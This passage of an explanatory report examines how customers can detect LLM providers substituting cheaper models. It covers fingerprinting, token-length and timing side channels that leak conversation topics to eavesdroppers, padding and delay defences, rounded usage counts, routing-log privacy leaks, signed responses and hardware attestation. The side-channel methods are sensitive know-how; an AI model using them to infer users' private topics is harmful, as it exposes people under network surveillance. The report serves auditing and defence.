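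Price was a poor guide, as it was at GateScope's gateways. Service A sold GPT-5 at the official price and Gemini 2.0 Flash at about seven times the official price, and both failed the fingerprint test. Across the 24 endpoints, price did not predict how much accuracy fell.

### Divergence and proof of substitution

According to Zhang and colleagues, a difference in accuracy, response time, token counts or the distribution of answers shows that an endpoint doesn't reproduce the official service, but it doesn't identify the cause or the model. They call evidence "consistent with model substitution" only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they say that such a match supports the conclusion but doesn't prove it. They use "deceptive model claim" for cases where a service sold one model name while the fingerprint matched another, without asserting that the operator meant to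 deceive.

Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right fingerprint at all three services, but its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, was 83.82% at the official service and about 37% at the others. The researchers suspect that the other services ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. If so, customers received a much worse product even though the model was not switched, and the natural check would be the reasoning token counts on those questions.

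They nevertheless recommend avoiding an endpoint if its latency coefficient of variation exceeds 0.15 over at least three sessions on a benchmark. If that limit applies to individual responses, the official GPT-4o service in GateScope's table would fail on every type of question, because its coefficients range from 0.35 to 0.67. Basing the limit on the official service's own variation would avoid rejecting the genuine model.

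## What batching, padding and rounding take away

A genuine service can have erratic timing, as the official GPT-4o did in GateScope's table. A provider can also deliver, report or price its answers in a way that makes two models look alike. It may do so for reasons other than hiding a switch, such as grouping tokens to cut network traffic or padding packets to protect users from eavesdroppers. These practices differ in how much evidence of a switch they remove, and packet padding, which several large providers have adopted, removes almost none.

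### What an eavesdropper can learn

In March 2024, Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* described an attack that researchers at Ben Gurion University had reported to the company. When a service streams one token per packet, the size of each encrypted packet reveals the token's length. In Cloudflare's example, a 95-byte packet carried "Port" and a 93-byte packet carried "ug". The researchers gave sequences of these lengths to a language model, which guessed the text. They claimed that, under ideal conditions, they could reconstruct 29% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 55%.

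Timing can reveal information even when lengths are hidden. Carlini and Nasr used only the delays between packets to infer the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or coding help, with over 90% precision on openly available systems. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could tell specific messages apart or infer the user's language. Their attack still worked after the services had started hiding lengths.

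In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained classifiers on both the sizes and timing of encrypted traffic to pick out conversations about money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. For 17 of the models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the money laundering conversations with no false flags, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic. The projection extends results from a much smaller test, but the risk is serious for someone whose government monitors the network for banned subjects.

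### Chunked delivery

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how many tokens each service released at a time. Most released one, but Claude 3 Haiku released about 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro about 18 and Gemini 1.5 Flash about 55. They think these providers group tokens to reduce the number of network events or screen updates rather than to protect privacy.

At Gemini 1.5 Flash's rate, a 300-token answer would arrive in six pieces. Suppose model A sends six pieces of 50 tokens. Each piece takes 0.83 seconds to fill, so the first text appears after 11.6 seconds instead of 10.8. The other 250 tokens arrive over the next 4.2 seconds, still 60 tokens per second. Model B would send its last 250 tokens in 2.1 seconds, or 120 per second. These rates would be the same if the server released whatever it had every half-second, because A's pieces would then contain 30 tokens and B's 60.

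The customer and any eavesdropper do lose the gaps between individual tokens, and with them the uneven rhythm of speculative decoding, where a small model drafts text for a large one to check. In one paper collected in Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, researchers used the traffic patterns of speculative decoding to work out which of 50 prompts a user had sent. They were right more than 75% of the time with each of four decoding methods at a low temperature. Their proposed defences include grouping tokens.

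Grouping tokens protects some services much better than others. When McDonald and Bar Or simulated sending five tokens at a time, most of the risk disappeared for most of the models they tried. For GPT-4o mini, however, the classifier's score fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%, and they could not explain why. A score of 100% means that the classifier finds every target conversation and never flags another. Among real services, the classifier scored 91.2% on Claude 3 Haiku, which sent six tokens at a time, but only 77.5% on Amazon's Nova Pro, which seemed to send one at a time.

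### Padding packets

Cloudflare's fix was to add a field called "p" to every piece of the stream and fill it with a random number of characters. The answer doesn't change, and the customer's software ignores the extra field. Cloudflare applied this to the models it hosts and to all streams that pass through its gateway, including those from providers with no padding of their own.

Other companies followed after McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had defences in place by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Some providers declined to make changes and others never replied. According to Microsoft's announcement of *Whisper Leak*, OpenAI puts the random text in a field called "obfuscation", Azure copied this approach, and Mistral uses a field called "p", as Cloudflare does. OpenAI's padding is on by default, according to its Java library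 documentation, *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, but a customer who trusts the network can turn it off to save bandwidth.

Padding lowered the classifier's score on GPT-4o mini at Azure only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical, and other results in *Whisper Leak* partly support this. In the main experiment, a classifier for the same Azure model had a similar score, 93.4%. When one conversation in 10,000 was a target, it could find 5% of the targets without false flags, but when it tried to find 10%, only about one flag in 43 was right. An eavesdropper might therefore still find a few target conversations, but would gain little if they needed most of them.

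McDonald and Bar Or also tested fake packets, which disguise timing as well as size. These lowered the score from timing alone by 3 to 8 percentage points on most models, but barely changed it for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Large. They typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Sending packets of equal size at a fixed rate would protect users better, but it adds delay as well as traffic.

Padding doesn't affect a customer who is looking for a switch, because the customer's software sees the decrypted text without the padding. The token count, timing and charge stay the same. Padding should make it harder for someone on the network to identify the model, because packet size is one of the features Pouryousef and colleagues used to identify models. They also used timing, which random padding doesn't change.

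### Delay

A provider can also change the response time by holding text back. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) proposes such a delay to protect prompt caches. When customers share a cache, a quick first token reveals that someone else has recently sent a prompt with the same beginning, and an attacker can use this to guess the prompt piece by piece. Mirage still uses the cache but holds the answer at the gateway until about the time an uncached response would have started. The GPU keeps running at full speed and can serve other customers in the meantime.

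A fixed delay would be easy to recognise, because natural response times rise and fall with load. Mirage therefore draws each target time from a running estimate of recent uncached responses. It also delays every piece of text in a response by the same amount, because if the gateway held back only the first token, the text that built up behind it would arrive in a burst.

A shift of 9.6 seconds would make B's first visible word appear after 10.8 seconds, as A's does. But B would still write at 120 tokens per second and finish after 13.3 seconds, 2.5 seconds before A. Mirage doesn't have this problem because the same model writes the answer with or without the cache. To hide a switch to a different model, the provider would also have to slow down the text output.

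| Delivery | A's first and last text | B's first and last text | Measured speed, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 10.8 s, 15.8 s | 1.2 s, 3.7 s | 60 and 120 |
| Six pieces | 11.6 s, 15.8 s | 1.7 s, 3.7 s | 60 and 120 |
| B shifted by 9.6 s | 10.8 s, 15.8 s | 10.8 s, 13.3 s | 60 and 120 |
| B shifted and slowed to A's speed | 10.8 s, 15.8 s | 10.8 s, 15.8 s | 60 and 60 |

The delay in the bottom row removes any difference the customer could measure in an average response, but it also removes B's speed advantage. The customer waits 15.8 seconds for an answer that was ready after 3.7. Caching involves the same trade-off. It often cuts the wait for the first token by as much as 73%, and a provider that delayed every cached response to hide the difference would lose that benefit. Yan and Zhang reduce the loss by delaying answers only after someone has tried many different continuations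 of the same sensitive text. A provider that wanted to conceal B would have to delay all of B's answers, but it would still save money because B costs less to run.

Delay also can't speed up a slow model. If the replacement is slower than the requested model, as Opus 5 is compared with Opus 5.5, the provider could match the two only by slowing down all the genuine answers. Mirage also doesn't hide token counts, so if a provider delayed B's answers in a similar way, the usage record would still show 1,080 prompt tokens where A's tokenizer would count 1,000.

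### Routers that work to a deadline

Some routers narrow timing differences as a side effect of avoiding late answers. Patel and colleagues' router, BEAR, has a deadline for the first token of each answer. It estimates how long each model would take under its current load and rules out those that would miss it. From the rest, it picks the model with the best predicted balance of accuracy and cost.

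Patel and colleagues tested BEAR with three Qwen3 models of 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters on their own servers. As requests arrived faster, BEAR sent a growing share to the smallest model, though it still used the larger ones when they could meet the deadline. With late answers counted as worthless, it delivered 63% more value on average than two earlier routers that also account for delay. A provider would therefore have good reason to use such a router even if it had never considered what customers can measure.

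The study didn't look at detection, but an example shows how this routing could affect a customer's measurements. Suppose the deadline is one second and reasoning is switched off. At a quiet hour, A starts writing after 0.8 seconds. At a busy hour, A would need 1.5 seconds, so the router chooses B, which starts after 0.7 seconds even though its own machine is busy too. The customer sees almost the same delay at both times and may conclude that the service copes well with load. The output speed could reveal the switch, because it would rise at the busy hour unless B's machine was so overloaded that it wrote at half its normal speed.

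### Rounding token counts

Rounding to multiples of 64, as OpenAI may do with some reasoning counts, would hardly affect the example, but rounding to larger multiples could completely hide the difference between A and B.

| Rule for reporting reasoning tokens | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count | 600 | 100 |
| Up to a multiple of 64 | 640 | 128 |
| Up to a multiple of 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| To the nearest multiple of 1,024 | 1,024 | 0 |

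The direction of rounding matters as much as the step size. Rounding up to a multiple of 1,024 removes the 500-token gap, but rounding to the nearest multiple doubles it.

Even when the typical rounded counts match, A's longest answers may still have higher counts than any of B's. If A's reasoning is spread evenly between 200 and 1,200 tokens, about 18% of its answers exceed 1,024 and are reported as 2,048, while none of B's are. If B answered one request in ten, the share reported as 2,048 would fall from about 18% to 16%. The customer would need more than 3,000 responses to detect that change reliably, compared with a few dozen if the counts were exact.

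A customer can recover the exact token count from the bill if the provider rounds the usage record but charges for the exact number of tokens. A's charge of $0.055 includes $0.010 for input, which leaves $0.045, the price of 900 output tokens. Subtracting the 300 tokens of visible answer gives the original 600 reasoning tokens. To prevent this, the provider would have to charge for the rounded count too. A's answer would then cost $0.0762, or 39% more, because the customer would be paying for 424 tokens that no model generated. If the provider rounded down instead, it would give away $0.03 of reasoning.

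Rounding the prompt count is less effective, because the customer chooses the prompt. Suppose the provider rounds up to multiples of 1,024. With A's tokenizer, the reported count jumps from 1,024 to 2,048 when the prompt passes 1,024 tokens. B's tokenizer produces 8% more tokens from the same text, so its count jumps when the prompt is only about 948 tokens long by A's count. The customer can find the jump in about ten probes by halving the range each time. This doesn't work for reasoning, because the customer can't control its length so precisely.

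### Flat prices

If a router charges the same price per token for all its answers, the bill hides which model's price list applies, but the customer can still calculate the number of tokens from the charge. A flat fee per request or per month hides the token count as well. The provider then loses money on customers with long or difficult requests, while customers with easy requests pay more than their share.

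Usage limits control that loss and can also cause a switch, as they did for GPT-5 users in ChatGPT. A flat price can therefore give the provider a reason to switch models while removing the charge that might have revealed the switch.

Flat prices do have a privacy benefit. A company's finance department can often see how much each employee spent on each model. If the model depends on the subject of the request, the department can infer something about what the employee asked.

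### What routing logs reveal about users

In an October preprint, *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, Chen (2026) measured how much a router's choices reveal. The study covers 1.7 million real requests from two public chat-log collections. Chen ran two routers that choose between a strong and a weak model, and one that sorts requests by subject. Logs usually contain token counts, which can already hint that a request is sensitive because sensitive requests often differ in length from others. Chen therefore compared requests of the same length to measure what the choice of model adds.

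Chen set one of the routers, RouteLLM, to send about half of requests to the strong model. Requests involving harassment or self-harm reached the strong model 19 percentage points less often than comparable requests, while sexual requests reached it 10 points more often. Medical requests reached it 31 points less often, but Chen treats this result as exploratory because the language models that labelled those requests failed a validity check. The other two-model router sent all four categories to the strong model less often, although its gap for self-harm was too small to distinguish from zero on new prompts.

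The 19-point figure comes from an analysis that Chen added after the planned one. People often send chatbots the same prompts, and 61% of the harassment requests in the test data repeated a prompt from the data Chen had used to explore the question. The planned analysis included these repeats and gave gaps of 24 to 32 points. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to new requests, even though Chen hadn't planned that analysis.

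A single routing decision reveals little about a person, but many together reveal more. Given twenty of RouteLLM's decisions for each of two users, Chen's method would correctly tell which one often asked medical questions and which never did 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell short of the 75% target Chen had set, and it depends on the same doubtful medical labels. With the router that sorts by subject, the figure was 92%, which Chen considers an upper estimate.

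These records are easy to find inside an organisation. At least six of the eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms Chen surveyed can record the model and the caller for each request without storing the text. OpenRouter and LiteLLM do so by default. Every member of an OpenRouter organisation can see the model, cost and timing of the other members' requests. Safety fallbacks could reveal more than an ordinary router does. Under Anthropic's current rules for its apps, a record showing that Opus 4.8 answered a request for Fable 5 would suggest a question about offensive cybersecurity, and one showing that Opus 5 answered would suggest a question about biology.

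Chen's most successful defence adjusts the router separately for each sensitive category, so that requests in that category reach the strong model as often as others of the same length. On real traffic, this removed the gap in how often requests reached the strong model when the category labels were accurate, and half of it when a lightweight classifier supplied them. On RouterBench, a collection of test results for comparing routers, the defence reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, though gaps of up to 6.4 points remained. The small loss of accuracy makes sense, because much of the original gap had little to do with quality. The routers' gaps on sensitive subjects ranged from 13 to 42 points, compared with only 1 to 11 for a hypothetical router given the exact amount each request would gain from the strong model.

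Simpler defences did badly. Keeping the same model for a whole conversation barely helped. Treating all the sensitive categories as one group failed because their gaps differ in size and sometimes in direction. Chen also tried giving every user the same proportion of strong answers, but this removed most of the router's benefit, by the router's own estimate. In another exploratory result, an attacker who read the decisions in order could still identify users who often asked medical questions 73% of the time after twenty requests.

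Chen's results give customers who want to know which model answered a reason to limit who can read the record, but not a reason to do without it. The person who sent the request already knows its subject and learns only the model's name from the record, but a colleague who reads the same line in a shared log may learn the subject.

### Privacy measures and false reports

A provider that protects privacy hides information from third parties but keeps the customer's own records correct, while a provider that misreports gives the customer a false count, charge or model name. OpenAI's padding is a clear example of privacy protection, since OpenAI documents it, lets the customer turn it off and doesn't change the token count or the charge.

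Rounding can be honest or deceptive. A provider that announces that it rounds reasoning tokens up to multiples of 1,024, and bills accordingly, has an expensive pricing rule that customers can accept or refuse. If it presents the rounded number as the exact count, its report is false. Delay is harder to classify because the provider makes no statement. Slowing cached answers protects other customers' prompts, but a provider that slows B's answers to match A's, when the customer has paid for A and doesn't know about B, has no such purpose.

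Measurements may not distinguish an honest provider from a dishonest one. *Token Inflation* shows that a dishonest provider that controls the evidence can defeat published audits of token counts. Cai and colleagues also describe a provider that recognises well-known test prompts and sends only those to the genuine model. Probes that resemble the customer's ordinary work partly address this, because the provider would find them harder to recognise.

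### Evidence that could replace inference

A developer could use a private cryptographic key to sign a statement for each response. The statement would include the model version, the effort setting, the token counts, and hashes of the request and the answer, which would change if the text did. The customer would check the signature with the developer's public key. A gateway could no longer buy an answer from B and label it as A's, because changing the model name would invalidate the signature. The hashes would prevent the gateway from attaching a genuine statement to a different answer.

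The signed text might not match what the customer sent or received, because many gateways add instructions to the request or convert the response to another format. A signature also proves only who made the statement, so a developer that served B could still sign a statement naming A. The customer would then, however, have a record that the developer couldn't later disown.

An outside auditor with complete routing logs could count switches directly and report, for example, that B answered 40 of 200 requests. A customer working from timing has to estimate that share and allow for errors. Chen's survey suggests that many gateways already keep the necessary records. To protect users, the gateway could remove callers' identities or supply only hourly totals for each model, since the danger Chen measured grows when someone can link many decisions to one person.

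The auditor would still have to check that the logs were accurate. One way is to send test requests from an ordinary account, time the answers, and then ask for their log entries. An entry that lists model A for an answer written at 120 tokens per second would need an explanation. Even accurate gateway logs would not record a switch made on the developer's side.

Hardware attestation would provide stronger proof of what ran. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter it. The chip produces a signed hash of the software and model loaded there, which the customer compares with a published value. If the provider loaded B or a quantized copy of A, the hash wouldn't match.

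Cai and colleagues measured the cost with Llama 3 8B on one H100 GPU.

| Measure | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Total output, tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Total output, tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% |

They consider the bottom row the most important for providers, who serve many customers at once and charge by the token. If A had the same overheads as the model in the 64-request test, its total time would rise from 15.8 to about 16.4 seconds, which few customers would notice. But the test used a small model on one GPU, which is an easy case, and the overheads could be different for a large model spread over many GPUs.

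Attestation requires the customer to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. It also requires software that outsiders can inspect and a reliable source for the correct hash of each model. The proof would have to cover every response, because a provider could otherwise run A in the protected environment and send some requests to B elsewhere. Cai and colleagues see adoption as the main obstacle, since providers must install the hardware and agree to offer the proofs.

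*Token Inflation* lists two other sources of evidence outside the provider's control. Cryptographic proofs can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing its weights, but Cai and colleagues note that they still require a lot of computation for large models. A third party can also rerun the request and compare the results. This requires a copy of the model, which only the developer has if the weights are private, and exact comparison fails even when the weights are public. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of two open models, with randomness switched off, and the services' answers never exactly matched those from the copies.
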